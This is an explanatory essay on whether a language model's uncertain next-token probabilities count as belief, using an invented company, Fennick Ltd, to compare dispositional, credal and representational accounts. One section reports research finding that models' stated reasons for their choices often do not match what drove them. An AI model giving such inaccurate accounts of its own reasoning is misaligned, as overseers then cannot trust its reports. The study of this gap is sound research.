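# When a low-confidence next-token distribution counts as a language model believing something

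## What a model's next-token distribution contains when it is unsure

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. When a good model completes "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" with "Virginia Woolf", people readily say that it knows who wrote the book, and perhaps even that it believes Woolf did. It is harder to say this when the model gives the right answer a probability of about one in eight and a wrong answer a somewhat higher one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a result is evidence of any belief, partly because they disagree about what belief is and partly because they disagree about what the probabilities measure.

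### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, most tokens are whole words. In other languages, they tend to be smaller. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a German title whose twelve words become 27 tokens.

For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

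p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1, which gives the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with four words and the prompt "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

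The formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a little probability on a wrong answer is not evidence of belief. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one token can lose probability merely because another gains it. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. Researchers therefore often report the logit difference between two tokens, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the toy case, the logit for "All" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", so "All" is about 1.35 times as probable.

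To generate text, a system picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the output can vary from run to run. Most systems sample, usually after dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally probable. The model's logits are the same in each case, so how sure a chatbot appears depends partly on a setting that its operator chose.

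At each position in the training text, training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model with only this training is a base model. Chatbots are trained further on questions with good answers and on people's preferences between responses. The first stage treats facts and wording alike, so if texts that state where a company is based often continue with "the", a well-trained base model will give "the" a high probability.

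### Inside the network

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward network) processes each position separately. Attention can use the current position and all earlier ones, and both parts add their results to the hidden state (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

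Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, follow the prompt "New Orleans is in" through a language model. The vector for "Orleans" takes in information from "New", and the vector for "in" takes in information from the whole phrase. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's vector for "in" alone, so that vector must contain all the information the prediction uses. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the final step as softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the last hidden state, LN rescales it, and W is a matrix with one row per token. Multiplying W by LN(h) gives each token a logit, which is in effect a score for how well the final state matches that token's row.

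MLP layers get special attention in the debate about facts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential comparison between these layers and a lookup memory. In this comparison, one set of weights detects patterns in the hidden state, and a second set adds a particular vector for each pattern detected. If "Fennick Ltd" were such a pattern, its vector might raise the logit of a city's name.

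### An invented company

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Fennick Ltd is based in". The company and the numbers below are invented. The true answer is Leeds, a city in the north of England.

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| the | 0.30 |
| London | 0.16 |
| Leeds | 0.12 |
| Manchester | 0.08 |
| a | 0.06 |
| England | 0.05 |
| everything else | 0.23 |

If the first token is "the", the most likely continuation is "city of Leeds", with probability 0.25. "City of London" has 0.05 and "city of Manchester" 0.02. In this example, each word of "city of Leeds" is the top token at its position.

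Greedy decoding then produces "the city of Leeds", the right answer, every time. But "London" is the most likely first token that names a city, so sampling will start with "London" more often than with "Leeds". Someone who looked only at the greedy output would conclude that the model knows the answer, while someone who compared the city names in the first row of probabilities would conclude that it gets the answer wrong.

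One possible reason Leeds gets only 0.12 is that the model lacks the fact. The training text may never have mentioned Fennick. The prompt still narrows the options, since "Ltd" suggests a British company and British companies cluster in big cities, so Leeds may get no more probability than any other large English city. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, point out that models in this position often name a specific city or day when their predictions reliably support only a country or a year. A model that lacks a fact may also give the same wrong answer consistently. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first movie. It consistently answered "The Gangster"; the expected answer was "The Kentuckian". They acknowledge that ambiguity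 in the question may explain the mismatch, since "first movie" could mean a first credited role or a first appearance.

The model may instead hold rival answers. Fennick might have an old London address and a branch in Manchester, and the training text might mention all three cities. Taparia and colleagues give a real example of competing names. When asked who voiced Gomez in a cartoon of *The Addams Family*, the same model always gave the correct answer, "John Astin", under greedy decoding, but sometimes gave "Ted Cassidy" under sampling.

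It is hard to tell from the distribution alone whether a model remembers several competing answers or is guessing among big cities. Confident distributions are ambiguous too. According to *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026), a distribution can be sharp because the evidence supports a single answer or because fine-tuning happened to favor one of several. Taparia and colleagues tried to separate the causes of uncertainty by rewording questions, sampling repeatedly and comparing five separately fine-tuned copies of a model. Disagreement among the copies was supposed to reveal missing knowledge, but on trivia questions it scored 0.50 at predicting wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement among repeated samples from Llama 3 8B scored 0.73. The copies all started from the same network and probably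 lacked the same knowledge, so the result is stronger evidence against this detector than against the idea that missing facts cause uncertainty.

About a third of the probability may have nothing to do with geography. The 0.30 on "the" is no evidence against Leeds, because the model may be about to give the same answer in other words. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, because words such as "computer" and "PC" express one concept but compete for a fixed total of probability. In principle, this can change the result of a multiple-choice test. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) illustrates how "whirlpool bath", the correct option, could lose to "puddle" because "bath" and "bathtub", which are not on the list, have taken some of its share. The same paper gives a limit on the effect, which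 cannot have changed the winner if all the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Manchingal and colleagues show a factual case in which "Paris" and "The" compete as first tokens. Their fine-tuned copies begin the answer differently but give the same one. Anyone who wants to read a degree of belief off the probabilities has to decide whether to add such phrasings together. The probability on "A" is harder to assign, since it might lead to "a city in Yorkshire" or to "a converted mill", which names no place.

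"England" is a coarser answer that is compatible with "Leeds", but it would also be true if the company were in London. Coarse names also have the advantage of being more common. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (2022) notes that "Yate", a small English town, is much rarer in text than "England". Responses that differ in detail can still agree at a coarser level, and Ellinger and Groh made use of this. They sampled twenty responses to each question about the lives of well-known people and looked for the most precise value that at least sixteen of them supported. In their illustration, responses about Einstein's birthday give different days and months but all fall in 1879, so the year has much more support than any single date.

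More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and all four could apply in the Fennick example. They also make the spread of a distribution a poor guide to uncertainty about the world. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared the two in scenarios where the uncertainty could be calculated exactly. The spread of the raw probabilities over candidate words had essentially no correlation with the calculated uncertainty (about −0.001). Grouping the words by meaning and recalibrating raised the correlation to 0.74, so the information was recoverable from the raw probabilities.

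### Output, information and belief

What a model will say, what information its internal states carry, and what it believes are easy to confuse. The distribution and the decoding rule together determine what the model will say. For Fennick, it will say "the city of Leeds" under greedy decoding and give a mixture of answers under sampling, and we can work this out without a theory of belief.

A model's hidden states may contain information that never reaches its output. Researchers have two main tools for finding out what they contain. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from hidden states. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that a probe's input is the hidden state, never the prompt. The second is activation patching, which copies hidden values from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Ferrando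 and colleagues illustrate it with a patch that changes a prediction from "Italy" to "France". Causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts, is a version of patching. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. When a patch succeeds, the copied values do affect the output, though they may not represent any fact about the world.

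Something can carry information without having beliefs. A 2024 forum post, *Scattered thoughts on what it means for an LLM to believe*, gives the example of the Eiffel Tower, which contains the information that it is in Paris, though nobody thinks it has beliefs. In the usual philosophical sense, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), to believe something is to take it to be the case or regard it as true, whether or not one is thinking about it at the time. Credence comes in degrees from 0 to 1. A person might have a credence of 0.6 that Fennick is in Leeds without having full belief, which means believing it outright.

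Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish a model's belief from any single output. They gave each model sixteen differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. They inferred one number per case from some of the responses, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the held-out responses correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. On this approach, every response is a noisy measurement of the belief, and a next-token distribution would be another. However, their cases require judgement about details given in the prompt, and recalling a fact, such as where a company is based, may work differently.

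There are four views on what would settle whether a model believes that Fennick is in Leeds. On the dispositional account, believing it means being disposed to speak, act and reason as if it were true. People in the discussion behind the forum post disagreed about whether a bare language model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but they all agreed that a system had this belief if it booked travel to Paris when told to arrange a visit to the tower. The credal account treats degrees of belief as basic and full belief as dependent on them, so it uses probabilities most directly. The representational account requires an internal state that has this content and functions as a belief; Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, use probes to look for such states. On the fourth view, the probabilities concern only text. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models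 are Meaningless* (2025), if language models have implicit beliefs at all, these are about statistical correlations between tokens in the training data. The 0.12 would then be an estimate of how likely a text that begins this way is to continue with "Leeds", and not even a weak opinion about Fennick.

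## Belief as a disposition to answer and act

On the dispositional account, to believe something is to tend to act, think and feel in certain ways. Gilbert Ryle gave an influential version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His example is someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person says so without hesitation, agrees when others say it, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. The person also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle counts all of these tendencies, not just the tendency to say that the ice is thin, as part of the belief.

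### The dispositional profile

Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) developed Ryle's remarks into a fuller account. An object has a disposition if it will enter state S, or is likely to, when condition C holds. Salt is soluble, for example, because it tends to dissolve in water. People associate each belief with a cluster of dispositions, which Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype, though "profile" is a simpler term. To believe something is to match its profile to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

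Schwitzgebel's main example is someone who believes the fridge has beer in it. Some dispositions in this person's profile are behavioral, such as saying that there is beer or going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, or related to conscious experience, such as feeling surprise when the fridge turns out to be empty. Still others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

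People often fail to show a disposition for reasons that have nothing to do with what they believe. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but keep quiet about it because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel treats these as excusing conditions, so Joe's silence doesn't count against the belief. Other conditions excuse a failure only partly. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer, it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates excused failures from the rest, but excused failures tend to occur in a narrow range of circumstances. If Joe denies having beer and no threat, lie or misunderstanding explains the denial, he probably lacks other dispositions typical of the belief too.

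Some people have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief, and nothing excuses their lack of the rest. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses words like "anarquista" as masculine when the situation requires it. Geraldine usually denies, even to herself, that her son smokes marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that even if we knew everything about Ellen and Geraldine, there would be no yes-or-no answer to whether they hold these beliefs. His *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that such cases are common. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* recommends describing the person's dispositions in more detail instead of trying to ascribe or deny the belief.

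In-between belief is different from low confidence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 about the outcome of an election is consistently unsure. Ellen and Geraldine are confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, so no single number describes their confidence.

Daniel Dennett held a related view, in *Real Patterns* (1991) and elsewhere, that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Someone playing against a chess computer can expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its program. Machcewicz-Grad (2023), in *On superficialism and natural-kind-realism about beliefs*, groups Dennett with Schwitzgebel because neither thinks that attributing a belief means positing a concrete inner state that causes behavior. Schwitzgebel's profile also includes experience, which plays no such role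 in Dennett's test.

### Applying the profile to Fennick

The 0.12 on "Leeds" describes what the model tends to do after one particular prompt. If the model believed that Fennick is in Leeds, we would also expect it to:

- give the same answer when the prompt has a different wording, such as "Fennick's head office is in";
- answer yes to "Is Fennick Ltd based in Leeds?" and no to the same question about London or Manchester;
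- infer that Fennick is in the north of England;
- book a train to Leeds when a user asks for help visiting the company;
- object when someone says that the office is in London.

The questions about London and Manchester are there because a model that agrees with everything would pass the one about Leeds.

If the model does all of this, it matches most of the profile, and the 0.12 is a local weakness. Schwitzgebel describes a similar pattern in people, who sometimes recognize a right answer they can't produce unprompted, such as the surname of an old college acquaintance. If another model has the same next-token distribution but says yes to all three cities and books whichever one the user mentioned last, it matches very little of the profile. We can't tell from the distribution alone which of the two models we have.

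A low-confidence next-token distribution also can't show whether a model is uncertain or has an in-between belief. A model shows ordinary uncertainty if it gives "Leeds" about the same modest probability in every wording, hedges when a user asks, and looks up the address before booking anything. If it confidently answers "Leeds" to one wording and "London" to another, it is more like Ellen. Experiments that reword questions, challenge answers and supply new evidence can help separate these cases.

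A language model may fail to answer a question for reasons other than ignorance. If an operator limits replies to a single token, greedy decoding will produce "the" and stop. A chatbot may also withhold an address because its instructions are to keep addresses confidential.

Whether we should attribute a belief also depends on our purpose. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but has only a vague idea of who the Pilgrims were. It is reasonable to say that she believes they landed in 1620 if we want to predict her score on a quiz about dates, but not in other contexts. A model that can complete the sentence about Fennick but can't plan a visit there is in a similar position.

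### The decoding rule as part of the disposition

The Fennick model names Leeds under greedy decoding, but under sampling it starts its answer with "London" more often than "Leeds". If we judge by this one prompt, our conclusion about what the model believes therefore depends on the decoding rule.

A model's disposition to answer also depends on the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, "London" is 0.16/0.12, or about 1.33, times as likely as "Leeds" to be the first token. At 0.5 the ratio rises to about 1.78, and at 2 it falls to about 1.15. Lowering the temperature therefore favors "London" over "Leeds" as the first token, but as the temperature approaches zero, nearly every reply becomes "the city of Leeds", because "the" is the most likely first token.

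A dispositionalist can accept all of these facts, since a disposition is always relative to a condition and the decoding rule is part of the condition. The network has one disposition under greedy decoding and another under sampling. A deployed chatbot usually has a fixed decoding rule, so only one of these matters for it. Two chatbots with identical weights could therefore differ in what they believe, at least in borderline cases. We should expect this if belief depends on what the whole system tends to do, though it sounds odd if one thinks of belief as something in the weights.

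Dennett's test gives a similar result. Saying that the system believes Fennick is in Leeds predicts its answer to this prompt very well under greedy decoding, but predicts any one sampled answer poorly. A single prompt is a weak test, though, because someone who remembered the reply could predict it just as well. Attributing the belief becomes useful when it also predicts the inferences and the train booking.

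### Causes inside the network

If a belief is a pattern in what a system tends to do, no layer or hidden state can be the belief. The structure of a salt crystal explains why salt dissolves, but solubility isn't a part of the crystal. In the same way, researchers could use activation patching to find a cause of the model's disposition to output "Leeds" without finding a belief.

Suppose a researcher copies in a hidden state from another run, and "Leeds" becomes the top token for one prompt. To show that this state underlies the whole profile of dispositions, the researcher would have to find that the same patch also changes the yes-or-no answers, the inferences and the choice of train. Even then, a dispositionalist would call the state the basis of the belief and use "belief" only for the pattern it produces.

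Schwitzgebel's position on such discoveries seems to have shifted. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel promised to abandon dispositionalism if science could ever point to the exact structure a person has when they believe their daughter is at school. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that representationalism assumes too much about how minds are built. According to Ludwig's lecture slides on that essay, Schwitzgebel now allows that minds might store representations, but holds that the dispositions would still be what makes them beliefs. Almost nothing researchers find inside a network could count against this version of the view.

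One can want behavioral evidence without being a dispositionalist. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticize the common method of finding an internal state and checking it against a list of features that beliefs should have. A state could pass this check and still be something else, such as acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A booking agent might accept that Fennick is in Leeds merely because the user's request assumes it. Like belief, acceptance can shape a model's output, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does, so a probe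 that only sorts true statements from false ones isn't enough.

Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. This is a convincing argument against relying on probes alone, but it doesn't show that behavior is sufficient for belief. In their own research program, Friedman and Duede largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states.

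### Choices and stated reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) looked for stable dispositions in models' choices. Each problem offered two options, for example two drugs, with ratings of low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and efficacy. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that had mattered most.

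There were 400 problems for fitting a statistical model and 100 for testing it, and each appeared in versions about drugs, public policy and software. Freedman and Toni varied the order of the attributes and the labels of the options, and sampled three answers to every prompt. They tested four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. For each combination of theme and model setting, they fitted the formula

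log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is option A's advantage on attribute f, from −2 to 2, and β_f is the weight that the choices seem to give that attribute.

The formula predicted 80.4 percent of the choices on new problems. A simpler rule that weighted all four attributes equally was 11 percent less accurate. But the attribute the model named matched the one that contributed most in the formula only 61.0 percent of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top contributions were nearly equal (42 percent of cases) than when one attribute clearly dominated (11 percent).

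Freedman and Toni also removed attributes to see which ones affected the choice, in 314 cases where the formula and the model's stated reason pointed to different attributes. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36.0 percent of the time. So the past choices were a better guide to what drove the decision than the model's report.

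They describe the result as a weak form of "superficial belief", limited to a particular kind of decision. Even this may overstate the result, because a tendency to put safety before durability looks more like a preference than a belief about how things are. Artificial two-way choices are also very different from recalling a company's address. For Fennick, the more useful finding is the gap between what models said and what they did. If an agent says that the company is in Leeds, we still have to check whether it books a train there.

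### Assertion and Moore's paradox

Among people, a sincere assertion is good evidence of belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though this could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining implies that they believe it, and then denies believing it.

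Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognize the absurdity of asserting something while denying that one believes it. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added "but I don't believe that" to each. Twelve models then judged whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say these sentences. The models generally rated them as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do.

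In another version, Robin was a pupil who had to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing it, so Robin's words are reasonable here. The models' answers mostly reflected this difference. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on, compared with 6 for ordinary sentences, and by 40 with reasoning off, compared with 15.

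Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models based these judgments on what a speaker would say. They described twelve possible situations for Robin. The models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. Most of the models rated Robin as likely to assert only what she believed, even against the evidence. If engineers had shown that a glass skywalk was safe but Robin didn't believe it, these models rated her as likely to say that it wasn't safe. Yet when told that Robin had said "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it", many of the same models rated that situation as fairly likely. Across model families, such mismatches occurred in 2 to 34 percent of the relevant cases without reasoning and in 27 to 58 percent with it. The models' written reasoning often cited a rule about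 the paradox, and for some models more than 89 percent of the reasoning texts named Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

All of these judgments are about Robin, not the model's own assertions, so the experiment can't show that a model which says "Leeds" believes it. It does show that a model can talk competently about belief and assertion by applying a rule it has picked up, and still fail to apply the same idea consistently. The worksheet case also suggests that when a base model completes "Fennick Ltd is based in", it may be doing something closer to reading aloud than to asserting.

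Bernard Williams raised a similar doubt in a 1973 thought experiment, which Vogt describes in lecture slides on philosophy and AI. Williams imagined a machine that answers questions but can't be insincere. He granted it only a lesser kind of belief, a "B-state", because humans can believe one thing and assert another. Chatbots that play roles or keep information confidential fit this description less neatly than Williams's machine, because they produce statements that conflict with their other answers, though this may not amount to insincerity.

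### Imitation and quasi-belief

The obvious objection to the dispositional account is that imitation could produce the same dispositions. Language models learn from text written by people who have beliefs, so they would tend to write what believers write whether or not they had beliefs themselves. Similarly, an actor playing a Fennick employee can say "our office is in Leeds" with conviction without knowing whether the company exists.

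Dispositionalists can reply that the actor's performance ends. Off stage, the actor won't send letters to the Leeds office or correct people who say it is in London, and we know it was an act because these dispositions are missing. If an imitation never broke down in any circumstances, it would be wrong to call it an imitation. Ludwig's slides give Schwitzgebel's example of aliens who arrive on Earth, learn our languages, make discoveries, express surprise and feel doubt. We would know that they had beliefs without looking inside their heads.

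This is a good reply to the claim that a system must have the right internal parts to believe something. It is less effective against doubts about experience, because the aliens feel doubt and a language model may feel nothing. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel still holds that facts about both behavior and conscious experience settle what someone believes. In his earlier essay, he argues that creatures imagined by Galen Strawson, which have opinions about the weather but can't act on them, count as believers because of what they think and feel. A language model might be the reverse case, with all the right behavior and no experience. It would then match only part of the profile on Schwitzgebel's account, whereas Dennett would see no reason to deny that it has beliefs.

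In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behavior can be suitably interpreted as that of something with the belief. The term leaves open whether the system has real beliefs. It lets people discuss whether a coding assistant quasi-believes it is writing for Windows or Linux without first settling whether the assistant is conscious.

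Chalmers also argues that we are best understood as talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. For Fennick, this would mean that two conversations with the same chatbot could involve different quasi-beliefs, for instance if a user has mentioned the Leeds office in only one of them.

Quasi-beliefs still require some consistency. Chalmers thinks that current models have a consistent enough core to support many quasi-beliefs, even if they lack them where their behavior is erratic. A model that answers "Leeds" under greedy decoding, starts with "London" more often under sampling, and agrees with whatever city a user suggests might not even quasi-believe that Fennick is in Leeds.

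## Belief as a degree of confidence computed from token probabilities

A model that answers inconsistently about Fennick's address may have no full belief about it but still lean toward one city. The credal account treats such leanings, called credences, as basic.

Frank Ramsey gave the classic version in "Truth and Probability" (1926), where he measured a person's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes a credence as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the proposition is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Fennick is in Leeds would pay up to 60 cents for such a contract. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) uses odds instead. The same person would accept a bet that wins 4 euros if they are right and loses 6 if they are wrong, because the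 expected gain (0.6 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 6).

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that credences don't depend on bets or preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about which mountain stands across the valley but is indifferent to everything, so no bet interests him. They conclude that we should treat "degree of belief" as a primitive concept rather than define it by betting behavior. On this view, a system could have credences without wanting anything, so a language model could have them even though it isn't betting when it completes a sentence. The view doesn't give us a method for finding out what those credences are.

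The credal account of language models is appealing because a spread-out distribution poses no problem for it. It is normal for a person to think Leeds a little more likely than London, and Manchester less likely than either. If the model's probabilities were credences, a low-confidence distribution would be a state of partial belief. We could say this without deciding how high a credence must be to count as full belief.

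### Tokens and propositions

People have credences in propositions, which are true or false, while a next-token distribution gives probabilities to tokens. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, regard this as the main obstacle to speaking of credences in language models. They also distinguish credences from beliefs about chances. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France believes it very strongly, but does not believe that there is a 99 percent chance of it. On its face, a token's probability is neither a credence nor a belief about chances.

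We can't simply treat token probabilities as credences. In the Fennick example, "Leeds" has a probability of 0.12 and "England" has 0.05. But if the company is in Leeds, it is in England, so nobody should be more confident that it is in Leeds than that it is in England. The numbers are fine as predictions of text, because next tokens are mutually exclusive even when the corresponding propositions can both be true.

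A credence has to be calculated from the token probabilities. One method adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of the same answer. Another turns the proposition into a yes-or-no question and uses the probability that the model answers yes.

### Pooling the ways of giving one answer

The pooled answer probability of Leeds is the probability that the model starts its answer with "Leeds" plus the probability that it starts with "the" and continues with "city of Leeds".

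| City | As first token | By way of "the" | Pooled | Share of the three, first tokens only | Share of the three, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.12 | 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 0.195 | 33% | 43% |
| London | 0.16 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 0.175 | 44% | 38% |
| Manchester | 0.08 | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.086 | 22% | 19% |

Pooling puts Leeds ahead of London. It also removes the conflict between greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1, since a sampled answer is more likely to name Leeds than London.

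To get the percentages in the last column, we divide each pooled probability by their total, 0.456. This step, called normalizing, discards the remaining 0.544 of the probability, which is harmless only under two assumptions. The first is that Fennick is in one of these three cities. If "Birmingham", "Bristol" and other cities had 0.10 between them, including them would lower the share for Leeds from 43 to 35 percent. The second is that the probability of vague answers, such as "England" or "a converted mill", would be divided among the three cities in the same proportions if the model had to name a city. The 0.43 is therefore best understood as a conditional credence, meaning the model's confidence in Leeds given that the answer is Leeds, London or Manchester.

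Holtzman and colleagues, who named surface form competition, corrected for it differently in multiple-choice tests. They divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, so that common wordings lost their advantage. For Fennick, this would count against "London", a likely continuation of "is based in" for almost any British company. The method may well pick a better answer, but the ratios can exceed 1, so they aren't credences.

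Pooling requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Manchingal and colleagues first merge answers that are identical when capitalization, punctuation and articles are ignored. That rule would merge "the Leeds" with "Leeds" but leave "the city of Leeds" separate. They then ask each of their fine-tuned copies whether two answers are equivalent, and merge them only if every copy agrees. A pooled probability therefore depends partly on a second set of judgments about meaning, which in practice usually also come from a language model.

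Pooling rests on a deeper assumption, which Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, that the frequency with which a model gives an answer equals its credence in that answer. People don't answer this way. Someone with a credence of 0.43 in Leeds and less in every other city would say "Leeds" every time if they had to name one. The variety in a model's sampled answers comes from the random draw in decoding, and showing that it reflects uncertainty about the world takes a further argument.

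### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues compute a model's credence from the probability that it agrees when asked a question such as "Is it the case that Fennick Ltd is based in Leeds?", rather than from a count of its answers. They call this link between agreement and credence the Minimal Assent Connection.

The simplest version would set the credence equal to the probability of "yes". This is too low, because the model might also agree by saying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more", which is a smaller version of the surface form problem. They therefore add up the probabilities of all replies that express agreement, including those several tokens long, and call the total as(p), where p is the proposition. Telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no" instead would change the text it is continuing, and the method would no longer apply to every model as it stands.

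The total is still too low, because some replies take no side, such as a statement that an AI model can't discuss the matter. Probability on a reply like this isn't probability against the proposition. So they also add up the replies that express disagreement, ds(p), and leave out everything else:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the Fennick model has an assent probability of 0.42 and a dissent probability of 0.28 for Leeds, with the remaining 0.30 on evasive replies. Its credence is then 0.42/(0.42 + 0.28), or 0.60. If the figures for London are 0.33 and 0.27, its credence is 0.33/(0.33 + 0.27), or 0.55.

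Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so Hofweber and colleagues offer a "Yes-No approximation" that uses only the words "yes" and "no". How closely it matches the full formula will vary by model. They also leave out replies that comment on the model's own confidence, such as "I am quite sure that Fennick is in Leeds". A speaker should say this only if their credence is high, and we couldn't check whether a model follows that rule if such replies were used to calculate its credence. Keeling and Street reach nearly the same formula in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). For the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", they too reject the bare probability of "Yes" and divide the total probability of all affirmative replies by the total for affirmative and negative ones.

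The formula measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed" belief. It wouldn't work for a model that can lie, that is, answer contrary to what it believes. If a chatbot sometimes refuses to give out the office's address, the result isn't affected, because the fraction excludes refusals. But a chatbot instructed to deny that the office is in Leeds would get a low credence for that claim, whatever information it had.

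The credences for Leeds and London in the Fennick results add up to 1.15, but they should total at most 1 because a firm has only one head office. We also have three candidate credences for a single proposition: 0.12 from the first token, 0.43 from pooling and normalizing, and 0.60 from the yes-or-no question. The comparison with "England" already counts against the first. To judge the other two, we need to check whether such numbers match the facts and are consistent with the numbers for related propositions.

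### Calibration of pooled answers

Confidence levels are calibrated if they match the rate of success, so that 70 percent of the answers given with 70 percent confidence are right. Researchers already had good evidence that base models are calibrated about the next token. That is enough to make their answers calibrated on a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is a single letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether models are still calibrated when they answer in their own words and the researcher pools the answers by meaning.

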